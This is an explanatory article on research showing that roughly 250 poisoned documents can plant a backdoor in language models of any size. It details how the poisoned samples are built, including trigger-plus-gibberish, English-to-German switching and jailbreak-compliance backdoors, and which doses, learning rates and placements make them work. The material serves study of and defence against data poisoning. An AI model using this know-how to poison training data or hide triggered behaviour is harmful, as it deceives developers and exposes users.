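# The 2025 finding that about 250 poisoned documents can backdoor language models of different sizes

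## What is data poisoning, and why was it measured in percentages?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker writes or alters some of that data so that the trained system does something its developer never intended. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are unusually exposed because their developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers have usually stated the size of an attack as a percentage of the training data. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich challenged this practice in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They reported that about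 250 documents could plant a simple hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much other text as the smallest.

### From web text to chatbot

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns its behavior through training instead of following hand-written rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the network whenever the model makes mistakes, and the model's abilities come from a huge number of these small corrections.

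Most of the corrections happen in pretraining, the first and largest stage. Software cuts the collected text into tokens, units roughly the size of a short word or part of one. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The algorithm then shifts the parameters so that the actual next token becomes a little more probable. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and many habits of style. The procedure treats false sentences the same way as true ones, so if a malicious page gets into the dataset, the model learns to predict that page too.

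A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers put it through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning, it receives a numerical reward for good answers. Post-training data is scarcer than pretraining data, and developers often check and curate it by hand, whereas a pretraining dataset is too large for anyone to read. An attacker without inside access will therefore find it easier to plant poisoned text on the web, but what the model learns from that text has to survive post-training before it can affect a user.

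### Backdoors and triggers

A poisoned document is a text that an attacker adds to the training data to change what the model learns. Everything the attacker did not write is clean data. The oldest poisoning attacks made a system worse at its ordinary job. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces them back to 2006 and describes an early attack on spam filters. The attackers filled spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on these emails began to throw out legitimate messages. Damage of this kind shows up quickly because standard measures of accuracy fall.

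A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present, such as a particular word, phrase or pattern. Vassilev and colleagues date the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the false label, so it put any image with the patch into the attacker's category but sorted other images as before.

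Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the trigger doesn't appear in the benchmark questions and sample conversations developers use to evaluate a model. An attacker will choose a trigger that is rare in normal use, both to keep the backdoor from going off by accident and to avoid suspicion. Testers can't realistically guess it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a million billion three-token sequences, and they don't know what behaviour to look for either. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), which deals with hospitals and health systems, warns that a compromised model can look the same as a sound one under standard tests.

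Backdoors are hard to find by inspecting a model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Language models have many legitimate behaviours that depend on a cue, such as continuing in French after a French sentence or producing licence terms after a copyright header. A backdoor is another such behaviour and differs from the others only in its author's purpose.

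### How researchers tell that an attack has worked

When the behaviour the attacker wants is easy to recognise, researchers report an attack success rate, which is the percentage of prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows that behaviour. They run the same prompts without the trigger as a control, to rule out a broken model that shows the behaviour all the time.

Much of the evidence on pretraining concerns a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To detect gibberish automatically, researchers use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the successive tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

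perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had a probability of 0.1. Fluent prose has low perplexity because most of its words are fairly predictable from the words before them, while random characters have very high perplexity.

Even a backdoor that only makes a model produce gibberish could be useful to a publisher, which could put the trigger on its own pages to stop chatbots from using them. Researchers like this kind of denial-of-service backdoor mainly because they can measure it directly on a pretrained model, whereas many behaviours that are more harmful can be measured only after further training.

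### The 2024 experiment

Pretraining a model is expensive, so early work on poisoning large language models mostly tampered with post-training data or imitated pretraining by fine-tuning a finished model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining data and then check what remained after post-training. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind, trained models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from an open dataset. In the main experiments, poisoned data made up 0.1% of all training data. The team placed the poisoned documents at random positions in the dataset and assumed that the attacker could not influence post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and then a form of preference training.

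The researchers tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. After post-training, the models with the denial-of-service backdoor answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish, defined here as text with a perplexity above 100 according to a separate model. Without the trigger, the perplexity of their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models.

The second backdoor made a model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's confidential instructions or a user's private data. For comparison, the team tried to extract the same text from clean models with a handwritten prompt. The backdoor did worse than the prompt on the 604-million-parameter model and better on the larger ones.

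Belief manipulation needed no trigger, so it was poisoning without a backdoor. The poisoned documents favoured one product over its competitor or made a false claim, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After post-training, the models were consistently biased towards the attacker's answer, even on questions worded differently from those in the poisoned documents. The attack could affect any user who asked about the subject.

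The jailbreaking attack was the one that failed. It was meant to plant a backdoor that would make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, but the rate of unsafe answers did not measurably rise. In the 2024 preprint, the team concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. They withdrew that explanation in the conference version, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The models had never reliably learned the behaviour, even before safety training, because it required coherent answers to unsafe requests, which they could not reliably produce. With the trigger present, they often rambled. The first explanation would make safety training a working defence, but if the second is right, the experiment hardly tested that defence.

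The models were also weak for their size. The team had cut training to 5% of the full run for that family of models, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. A more capable model might well learn things that these models could not.

### One million tokens

Zhang and colleagues found that 0.1% was enough for three of the four attacks, then looked for the minimum. They retrained every model with the most potent attack, the denial-of-service backdoor, at poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The results at 0.01% were close to those at 0.1%. The attack still clearly worked and survived post-training at 0.001%, but did not clearly do so at 0.0001%.

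Of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million and 0.0001% is 100,000. The smallest effective dose was somewhere between the two. The 250 poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is within this range and a little under half of the 1 million tokens that had been the lowest dose to work in 2024.

The comparison is rough. It works in tokens rather than documents, because the 2024 documents were short simulated chats. The teams also tested at different stages, Zhang and colleagues after post-training and Souly and colleagues on pretrained models. Even so, the 2025 dose was not unusual compared with the earlier results. A reader in 2024 could have worked out from those results that a million tokens, a few thousand pages of text, was enough to plant this backdoor in a model with 7 billion parameters.

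That reader could not have known whether a million tokens would still be enough in a larger dataset. All the 2024 models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant 1 million poisoned tokens, and lowering the share lowered the number in proportion. To find out which of the two determines the outcome, an experiment has to change the amount of clean data while keeping the amount of poison fixed, but Zhang and colleagues varied only the model size and the poison share.

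### Why large models looked safer

Researchers measured poisoning in percentages partly because of how they estimated an attacker's reach. Zhang and colleagues used earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on poisoning web-scale datasets to calculate that someone who tampered with Wikipedia alone could control up to 0.27% of the open dataset they were using. The attacker could alter only a fraction of Wikipedia, which was itself a fraction of the dataset, so the estimate was a percentage.

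Other work also measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation and found that the models were more likely to spread medical errors. In *Winter Soldier* (2026), a study of how to plant secret responses that appear nowhere in the training text, the attack required poisoning less than 0.005% of tokens. In a 2025 presentation for NIST, Vassilev summarized the threat as failures from poisoning only about 0.001% of the data.

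Training datasets grow with the models, so a fixed percentage represents more documents for a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best use of a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model trained at that ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model Hoffmann's team built to test the idea. If the ratio holds, a model with twice as many parameters needs twice as much text, and an attacker who must supply a fixed share of that text needs twice as many poisoned documents.

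The table shows what an attacker would need to reach a poison share of 0.1%, using documents as long as those in the 2025 study. The first four rows cover the model sizes that Souly and colleagues trained. The last row, for a much larger model, uses an estimate from Hoffmann's team that Vassilev and colleagues cite.

| Parameters | Chinchilla-optimal training data | 0.1% of that data | Documents of 1,680 tokens |
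|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 12 million tokens | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 40 million tokens | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 140 million tokens | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 260 million tokens | about 155,000 |
| 520 billion | 11 trillion tokens | 11 billion tokens | about 6.5 million |

One determined person with some software could perhaps get 7,100 documents onto the web, but it would be much harder to place 6.5 million and have them all end up in one developer's dataset. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the most capable models would be the best protected, and each new generation would be safer than the last without any added defenses. In its account of the 2025 study, Anthropic calls the percentage assumption unrealistic for much the same reason. Applied to large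 models, the assumption leads to experiments with amounts of poisoned text that would probably never exist outside a laboratory.

The reassurance depended on the required share of poisoned data staying the same as datasets grew. Zhang and colleagues used only one dataset size, so they could not check whether it did.

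## What did the study do, and what did it find?

Souly and colleagues ran a comparison that the 2024 work lacked. They trained models on very different amounts of clean data, added the same number of poisoned documents to each training set, and measured whether a backdoor appeared. If the outcome depends on the poisoned share of the training data, a number of documents that is only just enough to backdoor a small model should fail on a large one, but if it depends on the number itself, the same number should work on both.

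The Oxford group announced the results on 9 October 2025. The partners included Anthropic's Alignment Science team and the Safeguards team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Javier Rando designed and ran the main pretraining experiment, with advice from Nicholas Carlini and Erik Jones. Rando and Carlini had both worked on the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, and the new experiment used the same type of denial-of-service backdoor. Alexandra Souly ran most of the smaller experiments, which planted other backdoors or poisoned fine-tuning data. In a short statement on the results, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, UK AISI described the project as the largest study of data poisoning to date.

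### The 72 models

In the main series, the team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size. They trained versions of each size with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, for a total of 12 configurations.

In this series, parameters and clean data rise together, so their effects can't be told apart. A larger model might learn more from each poisoned document, which could offset the extra clean text. The number of poisoned documents needed would then stay constant only because the two effects cancelled out. To test the effect of clean data separately, the team also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, again with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. At each model size, these runs vary the clean data fourfold.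 They added 12 configurations, for a total of 24.

Two training runs with identical settings produce slightly different models because the network's starting values and the order of the data are random. The team therefore trained each of the 24 configurations three times, which produced the 72 models. Each of the three runs used a different random seed, a number that determines the starting values and the data order.

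The team probably varied the amount of training data only for the two smaller sizes because larger models take much more computation to train. The computation needed grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model has about 21.7 times as many parameters as the smallest and trains on about 21.7 times as much text, so one run takes around 470 times the computation. For the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the evidence comes only from the main series, where the effect of model size can't be separated from the effect of the amount of training data.

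The poisoned documents were spread randomly through the training data, so the number a model had processed was roughly proportional to how far it was through training. Halfway through, a model in the 250-document group had processed about 125 of them, whether it had trained on 6 billion tokens by then or 130 billion.

### A backdoor that is easy to measure

Each poisoned document consisted of an ordinary passage from the training data, of varying length, followed by a short tag that served as the trigger and then a long run of random tokens. The passages differed between documents, so the only thing the documents had in common was that the text stopped making sense after the trigger. A model being trained to predict the next token can lower its error on these documents by learning that almost any token may follow the tag. When a later prompt contains the tag, the model picks tokens almost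 at random and produces gibberish.

Most alternatives to gibberish are hard to test on a freshly pretrained model. For example, such a model hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it tends to continue harmful text whether or not a trigger is present. Souly and colleagues point out that a jailbreak backdoor would show only after safety training. Anthropic gives another example, insecure code, which researchers can measure reliably only after fine-tuning a model to write code. Using gibberish let the team test every model at regular intervals during pretraining and track how the backdoor developed. However, the 72 models provide evidence about only one very simple behaviour.

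For the test, the team took 300 excerpts of clean text that the models had not trained on. Each model continued every excerpt twice, once as it stood and once with the trigger added at the end. The score was the difference in average perplexity:

increase = perplexity with the trigger − perplexity without it.

Subtracting the perplexity without the trigger matters because small models write less predictable text to begin with. Without the trigger, the 600-million-parameter models produced text with a perplexity of about 25 to 50, while the larger models mostly stayed below 30. Using only the perplexity with the trigger would have counted some of the small models' normal unpredictability as an effect of the poison. The perplexity without the trigger stayed low and flat throughout training for all three numbers of poisoned documents.

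Anthropic treats an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a clear degradation of the text. In one sample, it gave a fully trained 13-billion-parameter model the opening of a medical paper. The model continued fluently about the dosage of immunosuppressant drugs, but when the trigger was added, it produced fragments of words and symbols from several languages.

An average over 300 texts can't show how often the attack works, unlike the percentages that Zhang and colleagues reported. A middling average could mean that every continuation was somewhat garbled, or that some were complete gibberish and others were fine.

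### Results at 100, 250 and 500 documents

At every model size and with every amount of clean data, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. With 100, the perplexity of triggered text never rose sharply. The table gives the results for the four Chinchilla-optimal models with 250 documents. The values are approximate because they were read from the published charts.

| Parameters | Clean data | Clean tokens per poisoned document | Increase in perplexity late in training |
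|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 48 million | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 160 million | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 560 million | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1.04 billion | 400 to 500 |

The largest model was trained on more than a billion tokens of ordinary text for every poisoned document, and it still learned the backdoor. Its output after the trigger was also more disordered than that of the smallest model, even though poisoned documents were over 20 times as frequent in the smallest model's training data.

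Even the weakest of the four results, an increase of about 240, is nearly five times the level that Anthropic considers clear degradation. The smallest model's figure is low because its triggered text began to deteriorate only after about 75% of training, compared with about 45% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 55% to 60% for the two largest. The smallest model's text was still getting worse when training ended.

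The runs with 500 documents support this explanation. The backdoor formed early at all four model sizes, with a steep rise between roughly 25% and 55% of training, so the smallest model had plenty of time to catch up. All four finished with increases of about 355 to 460. The two smaller models finished slightly ahead of the two larger ones, largely reversing the order seen with 250 documents. These differences probably mean little, since the scores kept fluctuating after the backdoor had formed. The 2-billion-parameter model's score, for example, peaked at about 625 and later fell by well over 100 points.

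By the end of training, the backdoor in the two largest models was no stronger with 500 poisoned documents than with 250. Once a model has learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, further examples seem to have little effect on the final result. The extra documents did change how early in training the backdoor appeared.

### Why the curves line up when researchers count documents

The timing provides some of the best evidence in the study. On a chart with training progress along the bottom, the runs with 250 and 500 documents look quite different. Those with 500 begin to rise after 20% to 25% of training, and those with 250 begin anywhere from 45% to 75%. Multiplying each percentage by the number of documents in the run gives the number that the model had met by then:

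- 500 documents: 20% to 25% of training, or 100 to 125 documents
- 250 documents, 2 billion parameters: 45%, or about 110 documents
- 250 documents, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters: 55% to 60%, or about 140 to 150 documents
- 250 documents, 600 million parameters: 75%, or about 190 documents

Apart from the smallest model, the runs agree fairly well on when the backdoor starts to form, which is after a model has seen between 100 and 150 poisoned documents, regardless of how far through training it is. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models are the most consistent. When Anthropic plots their scores against the number of poisoned documents seen, the curves for 250 and 500 documents rise at nearly the same point, and the charts for the two model sizes are hard to tell apart.

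The runs agree even though they had trained on different amounts of clean text when they reached the same count of poisoned documents. A model in the 500-document group reaches its 125th poisoned document a quarter of the way through training, while a model of the same size in the 250-document group reaches that point halfway through, after twice as much clean text. If training on clean text quickly weakened the poison's effect, the second model would need noticeably more poisoned documents before its backdoor formed.

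The text a model produces after the trigger stays normal for a long stretch of training and then deteriorates quickly. The number of poisoned documents the model has read grows during that stretch, so it can explain the timing. Their share of what the model has read can't, because the documents are scattered at random and the share is about the same after 10% of training as after 90%.

The runs on half and double the data support the same conclusion. In the 600-million-parameter models, the rise came after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the model was training on 6 billion, 12 billion or 24 billion tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter models, it came after roughly 100 to 200, on 20 billion, 40 billion or 80 billion tokens. These ranges are wide enough that the amount of clean data could still have a modest effect. They rule out a proportional effect, because the number of poisoned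 documents at which the rise came would then have quadrupled between the smallest and largest datasets for each model size.

In the charts for the 600-million-parameter models, triggered text also has high perplexity at the very start of training, when the models have seen hardly any poisoned documents, but it soon drops. This early peak is unlikely to be a backdoor. A barely trained model probably responds poorly to any odd string at the end of a prompt, and it improves with training. The later rise in perplexity is the sign of a backdoor, and it never appeared in the models trained with 100 poisoned documents.

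### The same documents as a share of the data

As a share of the clean data, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens come to

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, and

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, less than a twentieth as much. The largest model's share was about a sixth of 0.001%, the lowest share at which the attack had clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues. To reach 0.0035% of the largest model's training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents.

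The token count is uncertain, because Anthropic's account of how the team assembled the documents suggests a shorter average, closer to 800 tokens. Random tokens may split into more tokens when they are converted to text and tokenized again, which could explain the difference. If the documents averaged 800 tokens, all these shares would be about half as large, but the ratio between the models would be the same.

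The extra runs show more directly that the share of poisoned data did not decide the outcome, because they allow comparisons between models of the same size. In models with 600 million parameters, 100 poisoned documents in 6 billion tokens (a share of 0.0028%) failed to plant the backdoor, while 250 in 24 billion tokens succeeded despite their smaller share (0.0018%). The same thing happened in models with 2 billion parameters, where 100 documents in 20 billion tokens (0.00084%) failed and 250 in 80 billion (0.00053%) succeeded.

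These pairs are stronger evidence than the headline comparison between the smallest and largest models. Because the models in each pair are the same size, the result can't be explained by larger models' greater capacity for learning making up for a smaller share of poisoned documents. However, the pairs cover only the two smaller model sizes and a fourfold range of data.

### How constant is "near-constant"?

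The team tested only three poison counts, which limits the precision of the result. For each model, the smallest number of poisoned documents that would have worked is above 100 and at most 250, but the team tested no counts in between. That number could therefore differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5 without changing which attacks succeeded or failed in the experiment.

It is possible to work out how much growth this leaves room for. Suppose that the number of documents needed, N, follows a power of the amount of clean data, D, as models and datasets grow together:

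N = c × D^a,

where c is a constant. If a is 1, the attacker needs a fixed share. If a is 0, the attacker needs a fixed number. Between the smallest and largest Chinchilla-optimal models, D grew by a factor of about 21.7. The smallest model needed more than 100 documents, so a fixed share would have meant more than 2,170 for the largest. Growth with the square root of the data (a = 0.5) would have meant more than 465. The largest model needed at most 250, which excludes both. The steepest growth that fits has 21.7^a = 2.5, which gives an a of about 0.3. At that rate, each doubling of the data would raise the number of documents needed by about 23%.

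The results are compatible with either a constant threshold or one that rises slowly. Within the range tested, the difference would hardly matter to an attacker. It matters more when applying the number to much larger datasets, because slow growth adds up over many doublings.

Larger models showed no sign of needing more poisoned documents. In the 250-document runs, the smallest model needed the most, with the backdoor forming after about 190 documents, compared with 110 to 150 for the others. This could mean that the threshold falls slightly as models grow, but three runs per configuration are too few to tell, and the smallest models were also the least consistent from one configuration to another.

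The same curves make it plausible that fewer than 250 documents would be enough for the larger models, since the backdoor began to form in most models after 100 to 150. Only new training runs could establish this, because the documents would be spaced differently. A model in the 500-document group is trained on its first 150 within the first third of training, and more follow. In a run with only 150 in total, they would be spread over the entire dataset, and the last would arrive near the end, with little after it to strengthen the backdoor.

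The figure of 250 documents is the smaller of the two amounts that worked in the study, not a measured threshold. Some descriptions make it sound like one. In remarks quoted by The Independent, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, two of the study's authors, gave the number of documents required as "around 250". UK AISI's wording, that as few as 250 documents could poison every model tested, is closer to the evidence. If a developer removed 50 of 250 poisoned documents, this experiment would give them no reason to believe the remaining 200 were harmless.

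## Is it really the count, and what changes the count needed?

The experiments on the 72 models tested only a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, and poisoned text never made up more than about 0.014% of the training data. In further experiments that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues planted other backdoors in existing models, raised the poison share to several percent and changed where in training the poison appeared. The poison count again predicted success far better than the share did. But the count needed varied a good deal with the learning rate, the position of the poison and the number of poisoned samples processed at once.

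### Switching from English to German

One group of experiments used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI also released the model's training code and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The team could therefore resume the original training from a checkpoint and mix in poisoned samples, without doing a full pretraining run.

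The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger, a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. Unlike a backdoor that produces gibberish, this one leaves the model able to write coherent text. Most backdoors that could do serious harm would also need the model to keep working, so it matters whether the count rule extends to this case. The language of a text is also easy to check automatically, and a weak model can switch language as visibly as a strong one.

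Besides the attack success rate, which here counts switches to German, the team used two other measures:

- Clean accuracy: the percentage of prompts without the trigger on which it stays in English.
- Near-trigger accuracy: the percentage of prompts containing a similar but different phrase on which it stays in English.

Near-trigger accuracy measures how precise a backdoor is. If a model switched to German after any odd Latin phrase, it could still have perfect clean accuracy, because ordinary prompts contain no such phrases. But a tester or user would be more likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

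The training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters once per batch of samples, combining the corrections from the whole batch into one adjustment called a gradient step. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens, and the full training run has 143,000 batches.

To compare poison shares, the team resumed training from the halfway checkpoint, at 71,000 batches, and continued for 300 batches with shares from 0.1% to 5%. The model trained on 19 clean samples for every poisoned one at the 5% share, and 999 at the 0.1% share. If clean data diluted the poison, each poisoned sample should have had much less effect at 0.1%. The team measured the success rate repeatedly during training and plotted it against the number of poisoned samples used up to that point. The points from the different runs overlapped, meaning that after the same number of poisoned samples,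 the models switched to German about equally often, whatever the share.

These runs were short, at three hundred batches or about 0.2% of Pythia's training, and all the models had already trained on the same 149 billion tokens. The 72 models cover full training runs but, unlike these runs, only very small poison shares. Both experiments support the count, so the design of either one is unlikely to explain the result.

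### Many poisoned samples in one batch

In another set of runs, the team poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in a batch and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given percentage, the model needed about the same number of poisoned samples to learn the backdoor at all three spacings.

When poisoned batches had a higher density of poisoned samples, the model needed more of those samples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. At 50% density, 512 poisoned samples fit in one batch and provide only one step, while at 10% density they provide five. The measurements fit this explanation reasonably well, because raising the density only slightly reduced the amount of training needed. The team presents it as a hypothesis that needs more work.

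The density effect would barely matter for poison scattered through a pretraining dataset. If 250 documents fall at random into 143,000 batches, there is about an 80% chance that no two share a batch. The number of poisoned documents and the number of poisoned batches are then practically the same, so the 72 models can't show which one matters.

The team also varied how much clean text the model had been trained on before it was given any poisoned samples. They took Pythia checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each on up to ten batches of only poisoned samples. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. The team used the same learning rate for all three to keep the comparison fair. When they repeated the test with the learning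 rates from Pythia's original schedule, the number of poisoned batches needed stayed roughly the same, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

Four of these batches contain 4,096 poisoned samples, about 16 times the 250 documents that were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but the gap is in the direction that the density effect would predict. This suggests that a poison count isn't meaningful unless we also know how the samples were spread.

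The German backdoor was fairly precise. Poisoning did not change clean accuracy. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, then quickly returned to nearly 100% when the team continued training on clean data. A model trained on five fully poisoned batches and 995 clean ones after the 142,000-batch checkpoint also scored within one percentage point of the original model on each of eight standard benchmarks.

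### How the backdoor fades under clean training

The training data for the 72 models included poisoned documents until near the end, so the backdoor had little time to fade. In the Pythia experiments, the team tested whether it would fade. Once a model switched to German on almost every triggered prompt, they trained it on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more batches, and the attack success rate slowly fell.

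All the backdoors worked almost perfectly to begin with, but how fast they faded depended on how Souly and colleagues had arranged the poison. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. The team had only three arrangements to compare, so they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

The researchers also tested a backdoor added near the end of Pythia's training. They trained the model on five fully poisoned batches at the 142,000-batch checkpoint, then completed the original schedule with clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, which means each doubling of clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. The backdoor therefore weakened quickly at first and then more slowly, and it still worked some of the time at the end of the schedule.

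These tests cover a small part of a pretraining run. For Pythia, 1,700 batches are about 3.6 billion tokens, or a little over 1% of the total. A backdoor that survives this much clean text might not survive a hundred times more. It is also unclear how much fading matters while poisoned documents are still being added. In the main experiment, the 13-billion-parameter model processed an average of 1.04 billion tokens between poisoned documents, equivalent to about 500 Pythia batches, and still learned the backdoor despite any forgetting in between.

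When the team fine-tuned a model on poisoned samples and then on clean ones, 100,000 clean samples reduced the attack success rate to almost zero, regardless of the number of poisoned samples. Training on samples that directly contradicted the backdoor weakened it much sooner.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 samples

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so researchers can easily vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold. The attacker here is someone who can add to the fine-tuning data, such as a contractor who writes training examples. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this attack is than on how practical it is to poison the web.

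The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open model, which already refuses most harmful requests. The team tried to plant a backdoor that would make it comply when a trigger followed the request. Each dataset combined ordinary questions with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned samples, which paired a harmful request and the trigger with a harmful answer. The team trained the model for one pass through each dataset and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the answers complied.

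When the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, a fixed number of poisoned samples became a hundred times rarer, but the attack success rate stayed about the same. Without the trigger, the models continued to refuse.

The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer kept the number of poisoned samples fixed and added thousands of refusals. The team always included as many refusals as poisoned samples, so a dataset with 50 poisoned samples also had 50 refusals, whatever its total size. The ordinary questions and answers, which became a hundred times more numerous, have little to do with the backdoor.

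The team looked more closely at one model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, refused all of those without it and had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. But its general abilities had suffered. It answered 75% of the questions on an easy science test correctly, compared with 95% for the original Llama model. A model fine-tuned without any poison did even worse, at 50%. Both models lost some points because they failed to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, having been fine-tuned only on free-form answers. The damage was therefore a side effect of the ordinary data, and a developer who noticed it would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. Each of these scores is based on only 100 questions.

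The team repeated the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Dataset size again made little difference, although the model needed more poisoned samples than Llama did. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its service, so the team couldn't tell whether the model needed more because of the fine-tuning method, the learning rate or its size.

Experiments with the language-switching backdoor gave more exact numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers, some of which contained the trigger and an answer in German. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

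These numbers put a tighter limit on growth than the pretraining experiment did. If the count needed lies between 50 and 90 at every size, it grew by at most a factor of 1.8 while the data grew a hundredfold. If the count N depends on dataset size D as N = c × D^a, then a is at most about 0.13, and doubling the data would raise the count by at most 9%. The 72 models in the pretraining experiment gave a limit on a of about 0.3. The evidence for the tighter limit is weaker, though, because the team trained each setting two or three times on the smaller datasets but ran most settings only once on the largest. The clean questions were also much less varied than web text.

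Other researchers have since found the same pattern with different backdoors. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 samples. Their backdoor reached full strength at about 50 poisoned samples, largely regardless of model or dataset. With a different mix of training data, the threshold rose to about 150.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor in a model that uses software tools, varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. Success again followed the count, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples succeeded, even when 750 samples made up 49% of the data.

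In each setup, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes as clean data grows, but it can differ more than tenfold between setups, from 50 to 750. A developer therefore can't use the number from one experiment as a safety threshold for another kind of backdoor.

### Learning rate and position

The learning rate determines how far the parameters move at each gradient step. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers adjust it with a multiplier, and Souly and colleagues tried values from 1 to 16 with the German backdoor and a dataset of 1,000 samples. For a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack needed 90 poisoned samples at a multiplier of 1 but only 20 at a multiplier of 16. Lowering the learning rate also increased the number needed in Llama.

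Changing the learning rate thus changed the count by a factor of 4.5, whereas a hundredfold change in clean data changed it by a factor of less than 2. Lowering the learning rate is a weak defence, since it also slows down everything the developer wants the model to learn. But the result means that a published poison count holds only for the training settings used to obtain it. This applies to the figure of 250 documents too, and the team did not test how it would change with the learning rate.

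The position of the poisoned samples also mattered. In most experiments, the team shuffled them in with the rest of the data. For Llama, the team also tried placing them all at the beginning or all at the end. Random placement worked best for the attacker. It is also the most realistic case, because an attacker who adds samples to a dataset doesn't usually control the order in which the model trains on them.

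Poisoned samples placed at the beginning of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Placing them at the end worked very well if there were at least 100 poisoned samples and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate fell steadily, as it often does in practice, late poison had little effect because the last training steps were too small. Randomly placed poison worked about equally well with either schedule.

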